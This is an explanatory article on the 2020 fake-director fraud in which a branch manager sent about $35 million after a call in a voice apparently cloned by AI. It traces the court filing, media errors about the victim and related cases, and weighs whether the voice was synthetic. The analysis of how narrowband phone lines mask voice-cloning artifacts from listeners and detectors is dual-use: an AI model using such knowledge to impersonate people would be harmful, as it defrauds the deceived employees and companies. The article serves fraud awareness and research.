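# The 2020 cloned-voice fraud known as the $35 million UAE bank heist

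## What the court filing says happened

The "$35 million UAE bank heist" is the popular name for a January 2020 fraud. A company's branch manager took a phone call from someone who sounded like the company's director, read emails that seemed to come from the director, and sent about $35 million to accounts in several countries. Investigators in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) concluded that the fraudsters had used software to imitate the director's voice. The popular name is inaccurate because nobody robbed a bank. The branch manager worked for the company that lost the money, and he made the transfers himself because he thought his director wanted them. The original record also doesn't place the company in the UAE. The country's connection to the case is that prosecutors in Dubai investigated where the money went.

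The original record is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application of the United States for an Order for a Commissioner's Appointment* (2021), which is seven pages long with a two-page draft order attached. Rachel Hertz, a trial attorney in the department's Office of International Affairs, was seeking bank records on the UAE's behalf. The application was filed in the federal court in Washington on 13 October 2021 as case 1:21-ml-00887. Forbes reported on it that month. Other outlets followed, and several misdescribed the victim. Gizmodo's *Bank Robbers in the Middle East Reportedly 'Cloned' Someone's Voice* described a theft from an Emirati bank. Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft* called the branch manager the company's "banker". Dark Reading's *Deepfake Audio Nabs $35M in Corporate Heist* came closer by describing a deceived company employee, but wrongly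 called the company Emirati.

The slip is easy to make, since most people meet the phrase "branch manager" at a bank. But in the filing the victim is only "the Victim Company", without a name, a line of business or a country. (Forbes amended its own story in May 2023 to say that the victim was a Japanese company with a branch in Hong Kong.)

Voice cloning uses software trained on recordings of voices to make synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. In fake-director fraud, also called CEO fraud, someone poses as a company's senior executive and orders an employee to send money. This kind of fraud is older than voice cloning and needs no AI. According to Eric Priezkalns, the publisher of Commsrisk, a site about risk in the telecoms business, it works because the message usually demands immediate action, perhaps hinting that a big deal is about to close, and the employee skips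 the usual checks for fear of being blamed for a delay. A phone call adds to the pressure.

Business email compromise is fraud carried out through hacked or forged business email, and a criminal posing as a company director often uses it to reach an employee. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put losses from it at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud. According to PPC Land's summary, *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, the bureau's report for that year covers the combination of methods alleged in the 2020 case, in which an email in the chief executive's name gives the payment instructions and a call in a cloned voice backs up the request.

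### From the phone call to the transfers

According to the filing, the branch manager answered a call on 15 January 2020 from someone claiming to be at company headquarters. The caller sounded like the director, so the branch manager believed the call was genuine. He also received several emails, apparently from the director, about the same business.

By phone and email, the caller told the branch manager that the company was about to buy another company and that a lawyer named Martin Zelner had authority to coordinate the acquisition. An acquisition is a good pretext for a fraud of this size because it explains a very large sum, payees the employee has never heard of, and instructions from an outsider.

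Emails then arrived under the lawyer's name, including one with a letter of authorization supposedly from the director to Zelner. Finally, "Zelner" asked the branch manager to transfer $35 million to several accounts as part of the acquisition, and the manager made the transfers.

The request for the money came from Zelner, the supposed lawyer. The branch manager trusted the director's voice, which together with the emails made Zelner credible to him, and the letter gave him a written justification for the payments. Hertz attributed his compliance to "these communications" taken together. Her account doesn't separate the effect of the call from the effect of the emails, which would be hard to do even by questioning the branch manager.

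"Martin Zelner" should be read only as a name that the fraudsters used, because the filing does not allege that any real lawyer took part. Fraudsters can put a real lawyer's name on an email without the lawyer's knowledge. Oddity Central's *Cyber-Criminals Use Voice Cloning Technology in $35 Million Bank Heist* reported that Forbes had contacted an American lawyer of that name and the Dubai Public Prosecution Office. Neither had replied by the time Forbes published, but the lawyer's silence is not evidence of involvement.

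The money went from the victim company to bank accounts in other countries in January 2020. Hertz put the number of defendants at 17 or more, some of them still unidentified. By following the money from account to account, investigators in the UAE found two transfers to the United States. Two of the defendants made them on 22 January, a week after the call, sending $199,987.75 and $215,985.75 to two accounts at Centennial Bank.

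Those two sums, the American part of the case, come to $415,973.50, or about 1.2% of $35 million. Defendants sent the money, not the company, so it was at least one step removed from the victim. If the tracing was right, some of the money left the branch manager's control, reached the defendants and was sent on within seven days. The other $34.6 million or so went elsewhere, and the filing names none of the other countries.

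Hertz also did not say when the branch manager made his own transfers or how many he made. She did not say whether the fraudsters had broken into the director's email account or sent messages from an imitation of it, which would help show how much they knew about the company beforehand. The $35 million is the sum that "Zelner" requested. The statement that the branch manager followed instructions implies that he sent all of it, but Hertz gave no separate total for what left the company and did not say whether any bank froze or returned part of the money.

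### Why a court in Washington was involved

Prosecutors in Dubai cannot order an American bank to hand over its records, so the UAE's Ministry of Justice asked the American government for records and information on the two Centennial accounts.

Many such requests rest on a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which each country promises to gather evidence for the other. The United States had no such treaty with the UAE in 2021. Hertz told the court that her government was not required by treaty to help but generally did so "as a matter of comity", meaning courtesy between states that expect the same in return. The two governments signed a treaty four months later, on 24 February 2022. In *United States and United Arab Emirates Sign Bilateral Agreement*, the U.S. Department of Justice called it the first of its kind in the Arabian Peninsula. President Biden did not send it to the Senate for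 approval until 14 January 2025, in a letter printed with the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with the United Arab Emirates on Mutual Legal Assistance* (2025). In August 2026, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* page listed no later action.

Without a treaty, Hertz relied on a federal statute, *18 USC 3512*. It allows a federal judge to issue the orders needed to carry out a foreign authority's request for help in a criminal investigation, once the Justice Department has authorized the application. The judge can appoint a person, called a commissioner, to collect the evidence. A commissioner can require people to testify or hand over documents, usually by subpoena, and can serve that subpoena anywhere in the country. Hertz asked the court to appoint her so that she could demand the records from Centennial Bank and send them to the UAE.

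Congress passed this provision in 2009 to speed up responses to foreign requests for evidence. Before then, requests had to go to the district where the evidence was, and local federal prosecutors tended to put their own cases first. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Audit of the Criminal Division's Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021), which the department's inspector general completed three months before Hertz's application, describes this history. Foreign requests often languished for years, and in 2013 Latvia's prosecutor general held a press conference to complain about the delays. The Office of International Affairs later set up its own team for requests like the UAE's, including those for bank records. The office still struggled to keep staff, and the number of cases it opened each year rose by nearly 70% between the 2014 and 2020 fiscal years.

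That workload may help explain why almost 21 months passed between the phone call and the application. But the filing has no date for the UAE's request, so the case could have spent most of that time in Dubai.

Hertz had to establish relatively little. She argued that her office had authorized the request, that the UAE's Ministry of Justice counted as a foreign authority, that money laundering was a crime in the UAE, that the statute covered bank records, and that Washington was a proper place to file. For a search warrant, the U.S. Code also requires that the conduct be punishable under American law by more than a year in prison, but it does not require this for an order to produce documents. Hertz's legal argument did not depend on how the fraudsters had deceived the branch manager, so her case for the subpoena would have been just as good if they had used only email.

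Hertz made the application *ex parte*, meaning without notice to anyone it might affect, so nobody argued the other side. American prosecutors routinely do the same when they seek subpoenas in domestic investigations. She also argued, citing a 1989 federal appeals court decision, that the law requiring notice to bank customers when the government seeks their records does not apply to foreign requests. On that view, only the bank would learn of the subpoena, and not the holders of the two accounts.

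It is unclear whether the court granted the application. The order attached to the filing is a draft the department prepared for a magistrate judge, and its date and signature lines are blank. The letters "ml" in the case number indicate only the type of application; they stand for "Mutual Legal Assistance", according to a note on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Magistrate* page. OffshoreAlert's *United Arab Emirates* (2021), a separate listing of the same document, gives the date 13 October 2021 and mentions no order or later step.

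The lack of later court papers is only weak evidence that the matter stopped there. Under the draft order, Hertz could have issued subpoenas herself and met further UAE requests in the same case without applying again. Centennial Bank might have given the prosecutors everything they wanted without any public record of it.

### An account at second and third hand

Hertz wrote that the Dubai Public Prosecution Office was investigating "multiple targets" for money laundering under a 2018 UAE law. The filing accordingly focuses on the money, listing the exact amount and date of each American transfer and the last four digits of each receiving account. It covers the imitation of the director's voice in one sentence, in which Hertz reported that the Emirati investigation had "revealed" the use of "deep voice" technology. She named no software and described no recording or test, since a request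 about two bank accounts did not require those details.

The focus on laundering may also explain why Dubai was involved in a case whose victim was perhaps not Emirati, since prosecutors can pursue people for moving stolen money through their territory wherever the theft took place. This is an inference, because Hertz did not say what tied the case to Dubai. Nor did she say that anyone had been charged. She called the suspects "defendants" but described the prosecutors' investigation as still under way.

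Hertz was also passing on what others had told her government. The Emirati authorities heard about the branch manager's experience, though the filing does not include how they did. The UAE's Ministry of Justice put a version of it in a request, which Hertz summarized for the court, beginning her narrative with "According to Emirati authorities". She attached no statement from the branch manager and none of the emails. The court in Washington had no reason to examine the story because it only had to decide whether to appoint a commissioner.

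The most reliable details in the filing are the dates and amounts of the two American transfers, because they came from tracing bank transactions, and Centennial's own records would have exposed a mistake. The account of the phone call is less certain. It presumably rests on the memory of the branch manager, who had just sent away $35 million of his employer's money and had every reason to stress how convincing the caller had been. His story may still be true, and the emails, if investigators kept them, could have confirmed much of it, including the acquisition and the letter of authorization. But the emails could not have shown what the voice sounded like or what had produced it.

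## Who lost the money, and whether anyone was caught

Most accounts of the victim company go back to one article, which Thomas Brewster published in Forbes on 14 October 2021, a day after the date on Hertz's application. Forbes has since changed its description of the victim twice. Brewster first described the man who took the call as a bank manager in the UAE, and a later version placed him in Hong Kong. In the version updated on 2 May 2023, he manages the Hong Kong branch of a Japanese company rather than a bank.

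### From a bank in the UAE to a company in Hong Kong

Other outlets' reports still give the first version. In AI Business' *UAE Authorities Request US Help in Tracking Down ‘Deep Voice’ Scammers*, a company director phones a UAE-based bank manager he has spoken to before. He says his company is making an acquisition and needs the bank to authorize $35 million in transfers. In this version, the fraudsters fooled a banker by imitating his customer. Gizmodo likewise called the director a "business associate" of the bank manager.

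The second version appears in an older copy of an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI. The entry quotes the opening of the Forbes story, in which "a bank manager in the Hong Kong" receives the call. The stray "the" suggests that someone replaced "United Arab Emirates" with "Hong Kong" without changing the rest of the sentence, which would explain why the story had a new location but still had a bank manager. The revision probably came within months, because ProPrivacy's *The deepfake technology behind a $35 million bank heist in Hong Kong* gave this version in 2022.

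The AI Incident Database's Japanese page, *インシデント 147*, has the opening of the third version. In it, the call goes to "a branch manager of a Japanese company in Hong Kong", who recognizes the voice of his parent business's director. Forbes said in its update note that the UAE's foreign ministry had told it the company was Japanese and Dubai was leading the investigation. Hamid Al Zaabi, the head of the UAE's office for combating money laundering and terrorist financing, also gave Forbes a statement, so at least two parts of the government took an interest in how the magazine presented the case.

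Both bank versions contradict Hertz's account, in which the branch manager worked for the company that lost the money. The caller claimed to be at "the company headquarters", which suggests the manager was an employee and not an outside banker. Hertz did not give the company's line of business, so it could in principle have been a bank, but the fraudsters would still have been imitating the manager's own director and not a client.

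The third version is consistent with all of this, but its new details can't be confirmed from the filing. The document doesn't mention Japan, and it mentions Hong Kong only once, in the title of an unrelated 1993 court decision that Hertz cited. The public evidence that the company was Japanese is therefore the UAE foreign ministry's statement, as Forbes reported it.

The ministry was not a neutral source. The UAE sells itself as a safe place to keep money, so a robbery at an Emirati bank would embarrass it, while Dubai detectives pursuing thieves on behalf of a foreign company would reflect well on it. On 30 October 2021, about two weeks after Brewster's article, Faisal bin Sulaitin of the Dubai Economic Security Centre argued in the Dubai Media Office's *UAE intensifies efforts to combat money laundering and terrorism financing crimes* that protecting the city from economic crime would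 raise global investors' confidence.

The ministry's correction to Forbes is probably right, although nobody outside the UAE government is known to have confirmed it. The ministry had an interest in clearing the UAE, but it could have done that by saying only that the victim was foreign. Instead it named Japan, a detail that a Japanese company or official could have disputed. The ministry also belonged to the government whose prosecutors were investigating the case, so it was in a position to know.

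Some circumstantial support comes from Germany. On 17 February 2020, a month after the branch manager's call, the Consulate-General of Japan in Hamburg warned local companies about a fraud with nearly the same script. Its warning, *日系企業を狙った詐欺電話・詐欺メールに関する注意喚起* (2020), describes calls to Japanese companies around Europe since May 2019 that appeared to come from the main number of the head office in Japan. The caller posed as the president or a director, confided that an acquisition was under way, and asked the employee to email a lawyer and send money to a specified account at once. If the employee realized that the caller wasn't the executive, the caller hung up. In February 2020, a Japanese company in Hamburg also received emails in its president's name asking whether the lawyer had been in touch.

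No known evidence connects those calls to the branch manager's case. But they make it more believable that the victim was Japanese, since someone was targeting the foreign offices of Japanese companies in the same months with a story about a secret acquisition and a helpful lawyer.

No Japanese company is known to have disclosed the loss, though some do disclose such losses. Nikkei Asia's *Nikkei's US arm hit by $29m fraudulent transfer to Hong Kong* reports the media group Nikkei's announcement that an employee of its American subsidiary had transferred about $29 million on the orders of someone posing as a Nikkei executive. A privately owned company, or one large enough to absorb $35 million, might have preferred to keep quiet.

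Anyone searching for the victim is likely to find a different fraud from the same month. Lo (2020), in *HK$310 million Japanese bank swindle biggest of year so far*, reported that a Japanese bank went to the Hong Kong police in January 2020 after losing about $40 million. The Standard's *Bank and autoparts maker hit in e-mail scams* later put the loss at HK$314 million and dated the fraud to between December 2019 and early 2020. Both cases involve Japan, Hong Kong, the same month and a similar sum, and the victim in this one was actually a bank. But the bank's American branch sent the money to Hong Kong, and the fraudsters posed as one of the bank's customers, while those in Hertz's account posed as the manager's own superiors.

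### How the bank stayed in the story

Several outlets drew on Hertz's account but still described the victim as a bank. Newser's *Scammers Clone Exec's Voice, Steal $35M From Bank* makes a bank manager the subject of Hertz's sentence about a call from "the company headquarters", leaving the reader to guess which company's headquarters would call a bank manager with orders. Commsrisk reprinted her entire narrative under a headline about a bank theft. The technology site Unite.AI, in an article that the AI Incident Database excerpts, went further and cited the filing as its source for saying that the victim was an unnamed Emirati bank. Dark Reading was an exception and reported that a company employee had been deceived.

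The retellings also introduced new mistakes. ProPrivacy reported that the manager sent the full $35 million to accounts across the United States, but investigators had traced only about 1.2% of it there. *Warning* (2023), a paper on how well people can detect fake speech, describes a Hong Kong bank manager who sent only $400,000 before realizing that something was wrong. Nothing in the filing suggests that he stopped partway. The $400,000 figure is close to the $415,973.50 that reached Centennial Bank, so the American part of the money was most likely mistaken for the total.

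Since Forbes's last correction, academic papers have continued to disagree about who was deceived and where. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a classification of the harms done with speech generators, cites the Forbes article and identifies the person deceived as the branch manager of a Japanese company based in Hong Kong. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) still places the case in the UAE, with a bank manager who thought he was talking to a client. It also says the clone reproduced the director's slight accent, which Hertz did not mention. The paper's next example is a 2019 fraud in which an employee recognized his boss's German accent. Both examples cite the same source, so the paper may have confused this detail between the two cases.

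The AI Incident Database has corrected only part of its entry. Its earlier summary, in *Hong Kong bank manager*, followed the second Forbes version and didn't mention a Japanese company. The newer summary, in *Unnamed Japanese firm*, describes a "Hong Kong-based bank manager for a Japanese company", which combines the second and third Forbes versions and matches neither. The same page's list of the people and organizations involved correctly describes him as the branch manager of an unnamed Japanese firm, but the entry's title still calls him a bank manager.

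The AI Incident Database also lists Centennial Bank and the general public of the UAE among those harmed. Hertz did not allege that Centennial lost anything, and harm to the Emirati public makes little sense if the victim was a Japanese company in Hong Kong. Five of the six reports attached to the entry, including the Forbes story, mention a bank heist or bank robbers in their headlines, which helps explain the confusion. Readers who check the entry against these sources will again see the case described as a bank robbery.

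### Operation Monopoly

It is not publicly known whether police caught the people who deceived the branch manager. The closest match among reported arrests came in Operation Monopoly, which Dubai Police announced on 9 November 2023, according to Al Khaleej's *تفاصيل عملية «مونوبول»* (2023). Officers had arrested 43 people of various nationalities over the theft of about $36 million. They had also identified a leader and 20 accomplices outside the UAE, for whom red notices were issued, asking police forces worldwide to find and detain them.

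According to Ali, in *Operation Monopoly*, the case began when the lawyer of a company in an Asian country filed a complaint through the Dubai police's cybercrime website. A gang had broken into the chief executive's email, read his correspondence and, writing as him, told the accounts manager to send about $19 million to a bank account in Dubai, supposedly for the company's branch there. The account holder had opened the account in 2018 and had since left the country. The gang moved the money through several other accounts, withdrew it and put it in the vaults of companies that store and transport cash.

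While detectives were following that money, the gang broke into the email of a second company outside the UAE and took nearly $17 million more. The police lured suspects to the UAE, as Salim also reported, then arrested them and seized luxury cars and artworks. France, Hong Kong and Singapore helped the police, according to Hit 96.7's *Dubai Police dismantle international cybercrime syndicate*.

The operation described so far is large-scale business email compromise, but another description of it is much closer to the 2020 fraud. In Arabian Business' *Dubai Police arrest 43 suspects of AI-supergang over $36m deep-fake cyberfraud scam*, the police said the fraudster had copied the voices of directors at two East Asian companies. Using calls and fake company emails, the fraudster persuaded the people in charge of the companies' branches that their parent companies were secretly making acquisitions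 in Dubai and needed $36 million to close them. Al Shouk (2023), in *Dubai Police arrest gang accused of using AI to steal $36m*, also reported the use of deepfakes against two Asian companies. Ali and Al Khaleej mentioned no copied voices. The accounts also differ on the pretext, which was money for a Dubai branch in one and secret acquisitions in the other. The gang may have used a different story on each company, but the published accounts don't settle this.

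Still, the case closely resembles the branch manager's. Both involve an Asian company with a branch, a director's voice, a confidential acquisition, supporting emails, a long chain of transfers and investigators in Dubai, and their totals are only a million dollars apart.

The similar totals are the weakest part of the likeness, though, because the $36 million is the sum of two thefts, one of $19 million and one of $17 million. A company that lost $35 million in January 2020 can't be either victim. The branch manager's company could be one of them only if he or she sent roughly half of what "Zelner" asked for, and Hertz's account gives no hint of that. The payment instructions also differ. The first company in Operation Monopoly paid into a single Dubai account, while the branch manager was told to pay several accounts, which Hertz placed only in "other countries". None of the descriptions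 of Operation Monopoly includes a fake lawyer.

One gang may still have committed all three frauds. The police gave no dates for the two thefts, and the only date in their account is 2018, when the bank account was opened, so the gang could have been active in January 2020. But the shared method is weak evidence that the culprits were the same. The Hamburg warning shows that fraudsters were already using the pretext of a secret acquisition against Japanese companies in 2019, and many other groups could have copied it. Brewster's story was also two years old and widely known by November 2023, so Dubai Police would have had good reason to announce it if they had solved that case too. No known source links the two cases or rules out a link.

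Operation Monopoly suggests how the 2020 case could have reached Dubai. In that operation, the first company's lawyer complained to Dubai police after the money went to a Dubai bank. The branch manager's company may have done something similar.

### Trials and recovery

No trial or conviction for the 2020 fraud is publicly known. This is some evidence that there was none, because Dubai tends to publicize its verdicts. The Dubai Media Office's October 2021 statement listed prison sentences and fines against 20 defendants and seven companies. One of the cases involved $3.29 million taken from a company in the United States, but none resembles the branch manager's. The office's *Dubai's Money Laundering Court convicts 30-member gang and 7 companies*, published in June 2023, describes another large case, in which a gang stole AED32 million (about $9 million) in an online scam and its members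 received a combined 96 years in prison.

Missing suspects would not necessarily have prevented a trial. One conviction in the 2021 list was of a former bank employee whom the court sentenced to five years in his absence. Prosecutors would probably have wanted to publicize any judgment against even some of the "at least 17" defendants in a $35 million fraud. But they choose which cases to publicize, and a case can also end without an announcement or pass to another country.

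There is no public record of the victim company getting its money back. In the separate thefts of $19 million and $17 million, Ali wrote that Operation Monopoly had recovered the stolen money, while Al Khaleej said only that it had helped return large sums to the companies. In the 2020 case, the UAE's request to the United States could not have returned anything by itself, because the U.S. Department of Justice did not ask the court to freeze or seize the money in the two American accounts.

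The branch manager in the UAE case thought he was helping with a confidential acquisition, which gave him a reason not to ask around. It is not publicly known when his company discovered the fraud, but within a week of the call some of the money had already moved on to the United States. The Japanese bank that lost $40 million that winter did far better, because staff contacted the real customer, discovered the fraud and went to the police while most of the money was still in Hong Kong accounts. Officers there stopped nearly HK$240 million of the HK$310 million, Lo reported, and the fraudsters got away with about HK$70 million.

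## Whether AI cloned the director's voice

The case owes its fame to the phrase "deep voice." Hertz, writing for the U.S. Department of Justice, reported that the Emirati investigation had "revealed" the use of "deep voice" technology to simulate the director's voice. Unite.AI's headline, *Deep Voice Facilitated $35 Million Bank Heist in 2020* (2021), stated this as fact. The AI Incident Database's title for the case is more cautious and includes both "Reported" and "Purported."

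The phrase "cloned-voice fraud" raises the questions of whether software produced the voice and whether the branch manager would have transferred the money without hearing it. Proof that the voice was cloned would not settle the second question.

### The investigators' position

The branch manager could say only that the caller sounded like his director. Hertz attributed the conclusion that software had made the voice to the investigation, not to the manager. By the time she wrote, the Emiratis had identified some of the defendants. A suspect may have confessed, or police may have found audio files on a computer. A request for bank records did not need to include such evidence. It did not need to mention the voice either, so it is hard to see why anyone would have made that detail up.

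Hertz connected only two of the known defendants to a specific act, which was sending money to Centennial Bank. People who move stolen money may never have met the person who made the call, so investigators could have identified many account holders without learning anything about the voice.

The wording also does little to show whether AI cloned the voice, because "deep voice" is not the usual term for voice cloning. The Chinese company Baidu called its series of speech systems Deep Voice, but Hertz wrote the phrase in lower case and named no product. The phrase is more likely a loose variant of "deepfake", perhaps translated from Arabic.

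### Voice cloning by January 2020

Voice cloning was already possible before the 2020 fraud. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang et al., 2018) describes a Google system that could imitate a new speaker's voice from about five seconds of speech.

The first network turns a recording into a list of 256 numbers that summarizes the voice. Google trained it on 36 million short recordings of 18,000 people, adjusting it until two recordings of one person gave similar lists and recordings of different people gave dissimilar ones. The list doesn't depend on the words spoken, and the network can summarize the voice of someone who wasn't in the training recordings. The second network takes a written sentence and that list and produces a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the speech should have at each pitch from moment to moment. The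 third converts the spectrogram into audio.

The clones sounded natural but only partly resembled the people they copied. On a five-point scale, listeners rated the naturalness of strangers' cloned voices at 4.20, against 4.49 for real recordings from the same collection. For likeness to the right person, the clones scored 3.28. That was a little under halfway between the 2.25 for real recordings of two different people of the same sex and the 4.67 for two real recordings of one person. The clones also failed to reproduce accents, and the third network needed a great deal of computing. After a further test with voice-recognition software, Jia and colleagues concluded that the clones were not close enough to be "confusable with a real speaker".

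A Baidu team had almost the opposite problem, with clones that resembled their speakers but sounded artificial. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compared a summarizing network like Google's with a second method, which retrained an existing speech system on a few recordings of the new speaker. With ten recordings, listeners rated the clone and the real person as the same speaker more than 70% of the time. But the clones scored at best 3.16 for naturalness, against 4.66 for real recordings. The team had used an older mathematical method for the last step, turning the spectrogram into audio, and expected a neural network to do better. Jia and colleagues pointed to retraining as the way to get a closer likeness from a longer recording. So a capable group could have built a better system by 2020 than those published in 2018.

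A criminal could also get voice-cloning tools without working at Google or Baidu. A student released a working public version of the Google system with a master's thesis in 2019, and *Hello, It's Me* (Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues, 2021) noted that online services would clone a voice for a fee.

American officials already took the danger seriously. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, had announced a workshop on voice cloning for 28 January 2020, 13 days after the branch manager's call. In the announcement, the agency mentioned the "CEO scam" and claimed that researchers could make a "near-perfect" clone from a brief snippet, more than Jia and colleagues had claimed for their own clones. Mona Sedky, a Justice Department attorney, told the workshop that a criminal could follow a phishing email with a call from someone who sounded exactly like a trusted contact,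 VentureBeat reported. Hertz would describe almost exactly this method the next year. The security company Symantec had said in September 2019 that it knew of at least three frauds with deepfake voices.

Language might have been an obstacle, because both research teams trained their systems on English. If the victim company was Japanese, its director may well have spoken Japanese to the branch manager, in which case the fraudsters would have needed a system that handled Japanese. Hertz didn't mention the language of the call.

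### A live call over a phone line

A voicemail is much easier to fake than a conversation because the fraudster can make it in advance, throw away bad attempts and avoid answering questions. *Beware* (Alsever, 2021) describes a February 2021 fraud in which a pharmaceutical company's finance chief sent $200,000 after receiving a voicemail in his chief executive's voice. A follow-up email said the chief executive would be out of town and unreachable.

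The usual kind of cloning software causes an awkward delay in conversation, because someone must type each reply before the computer can speak it. Arık and colleagues' system took about half a second to produce speech, so the typing would have been the slow part. Typed text also gives the software little guidance on tone. The alternative is speech-to-speech conversion, in which a person talks and software changes the voice. This keeps the speaker's timing and emotion, but it was hard to do live. In May 2021, sixteen months after the call, the cloning company Respeecher was still planning a tool to remove people's accents in real time.

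How much this counts against a clone depends on how long and interactive the call was, but Hertz gave neither its length nor any of the branch manager's replies. She wrote that the caller explained the acquisition "by phone and email", so the call could have been short if most of the detail was in the emails.

The phone line would have helped disguise a cloned voice. A traditional line carries only frequencies between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz, and some of the flaws in synthetic speech lie higher. According to *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026), synthesis can leave metallic, high-pitched traces that are easiest to hear in hissing sounds such as "s" and "f". Detection software loses these traces too. In *SONAR* (2025), the signal that a detector relied on disappeared when the researchers filtered out the high frequencies, though retraining on narrow-band audio recovered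 most of the accuracy. Listeners may also blame any oddness on the connection.

But a narrowband phone line helps a human impostor just as much, because it also removes some of the detail that distinguishes one person's voice from another's.

### The case for a human caller

Only the word "revealed" distinguishes the case in the record from an ordinary fake-director fraud involving a phone call. Hertz cited no technical evidence of a clone and no confession. By January 2020, a voice-cloning fraud against a British energy firm had made international news, so an investigator who heard that the caller sounded just like the director could easily have assumed cloning. The branch manager could have too, and had a reason to prefer that explanation, since being fooled by advanced technology is less embarrassing than being fooled by a confident stranger.

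People do relabel old frauds as AI crimes. The FTC's workshop page, *You Don't Say* (2020), noted that many consumers already fell for "grandparent scams", in which a caller poses as a grandchild in trouble, and that voice cloning might make such scams harder to spot. Alsever, summarizing the same workshop, called grandparent scams "a version of voice cloning scams", although they need only a phone. Alsever also did not explain how anyone had established that the voicemail to the finance chief was a clone.

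Human mimics can be convincing. Wenger and colleagues cited earlier research in which actors reliably fooled voice-recognition software, and a case in which an impersonator got past HSBC's voice check. Sedky argued that fraudsters used to avoid the phone partly because a foreign accent could give them away, which lends some support to the cloning explanation. But that risk didn't stop the callers in the Hamburg consulate's warning, who posed as executives of Japanese companies. The consulate didn't mention cloning, and the callers often hung up on suspicious employees, which suggests that the voices often failed. A group that calls enough offices will eventually reach someone who believes the voice, and only that successful call will appear in a court filing.

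Other frauds of the period succeeded with no reported clone. The Japanese bank sent about $40 million that winter to people posing as a customer. Lo explained that such fraudsters often first infect a company's computers, for example through a job application, and study its executives and clients. Hong Kong police recorded 139 commercial email frauds in January and February 2020, while Symantec had counted three deepfake voice frauds a few months earlier.

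A fraud in March 2022 was a closer match in method. Lo's *Email scammers cheat Germany-based tech company's Hong Kong branch* reports that someone posing as a boss at the German headquarters emailed the branch's director and asked for money for an acquisition. She sent HK$11.36 million (about $1.4 million) in seven transfers over three days, and realized she had been cheated only when she reported the payments to head office. Police said she had lowered her guard because the emails addressed her correctly by name.

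No known source links either fraud to the branch manager's case, and the comparison has limits. The bank lost a similar sum, but banks make large transfers for customers every day. The German firm's branch fell for nearly the same story but lost only a twenty-fifth as much. Short news reports may also have left out phone calls. Still, the two cases show that AI is not needed to explain either the size of the loss or the acquisition story.

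A human caller therefore looks more likely than the headlines suggest, and would be the natural assumption if the investigators hadn't said the voice was cloned. They had access to suspects and evidence that outsiders don't. But confidence in the clone depends on how much one trusts that single finding, which the investigators didn't explain and which they made while mainly investigating money laundering.

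### Listening experiments

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 American speakers. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person. When a real voice was paired with its clone, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. Another 300 people judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. Longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge, so the branch manager should have had a better chance of detecting a clone in a long conversation than in a brief one.

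*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports an even smaller difference in how often listeners judged cloned and real voices to be human. Fifty British listeners heard 40 real voices and clones of the same 40 people. They labeled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real recordings as human, and the difference was not statistically significant.

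These figures can't be applied directly to the 2020 call. The clones came from software about five years newer, so the figures may overstate how convincing the branch manager's caller was. The listeners also didn't know the speakers, whereas Forbes wrote that the manager "recognized" his director's voice. (Hertz wrote only that the caller sounded like the director, and didn't say how well the two men knew each other.) Other differences have the opposite effect. The listeners were concentrating on the voice, usually in clean audio, while the manager was thinking about an acquisition. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that most such tests use short clips without any context, which makes them a poor imitation of a scam call.

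Listeners have also changed since the fraud. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people judged real speech and the output of 138 synthesis systems. Typical accuracy was about 67%, and people did worse on real speech than on most kinds of fake speech, apparently because they now suspect that any voice could be fake. A branch manager in January 2020 had much less reason to suspect this.

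Wenger and colleagues' experiments are older but more useful here, because they used the public version of the Google system. In a survey, 200 Americans compared real clips with cloned ones. For voices they didn't know, 17% said both clips came from the same person and 33% weren't sure. For Donald Trump and Michelle Obama, whose voices nearly everyone knew, the figures fell to 4% and 16%. If the fraudsters used free software of that quality, and the branch manager knew his director's voice well, he should have been hard to fool.

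Barrington and colleagues' results suggest that a good likeness need not be a clone. They also played clips of two different real people with similar voices, neither of whom was trying to imitate anyone, and the median listener took 11% of those pairs for one person. That rate falls between the 4% and the 17% for the older clones, although the two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison.

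Wenger and colleagues also tested the same software outside the survey, in Zoom interviews with 14 computer science students. Two researchers took part with their cameras off. One spoke normally, while the other used prepared clips of their own cloned voice to ask the students to open a website and enter their student ID numbers. All 14 did both without hesitation. The researchers had told ten of the students that this interviewer was ill, and none of the ten reported any suspicion afterward. The other four had all noticed something odd but said nothing during the interview. One student said that commenting on the voice would have been "quite the insult".

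The experiment involved a student ID rather than $35 million, and half the students didn't know the cloned voice beforehand. But it shows how a mediocre clone could have worked in 2020. The students believed the situation was real, so they explained away flaws in the voice.

### Whether the voice decided the matter

Biometric Update's *$35M stolen in voice clone as deepfake tech availability increases* suggested that the deepfake "may have ultimately convinced" the victim. That is possible, and the call probably mattered. Employees who doubt an email often phone to check, but an earlier call that seems to come from the director keeps them from doubting it. The call also gave the branch manager a reason to expect the lawyer's emails.

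But a human impostor's call would have worked too. The clone was decisive only if the branch manager would have refused the request, or at least checked it, had the voice been a slightly worse match. The Zoom students' answers suggest that he might not have. When asked why they had trusted the fake interviewer, several mentioned the real one beside it, and one said the invitation had come through their own department. The manager had similar reassurance from the emails and the letter of authorization.

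In Forbes's account, the emails also confirmed "what money needed to move where", which the call probably couldn't have done. A payment requires account details but not a call, and at the German firm's branch emails alone were enough to produce one. Too little has been published about the exchange to be sure, but the best guess is that the call made the emails more believable and that the exact quality of the voice mattered less than the headlines imply.

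### Evidence that would settle each question

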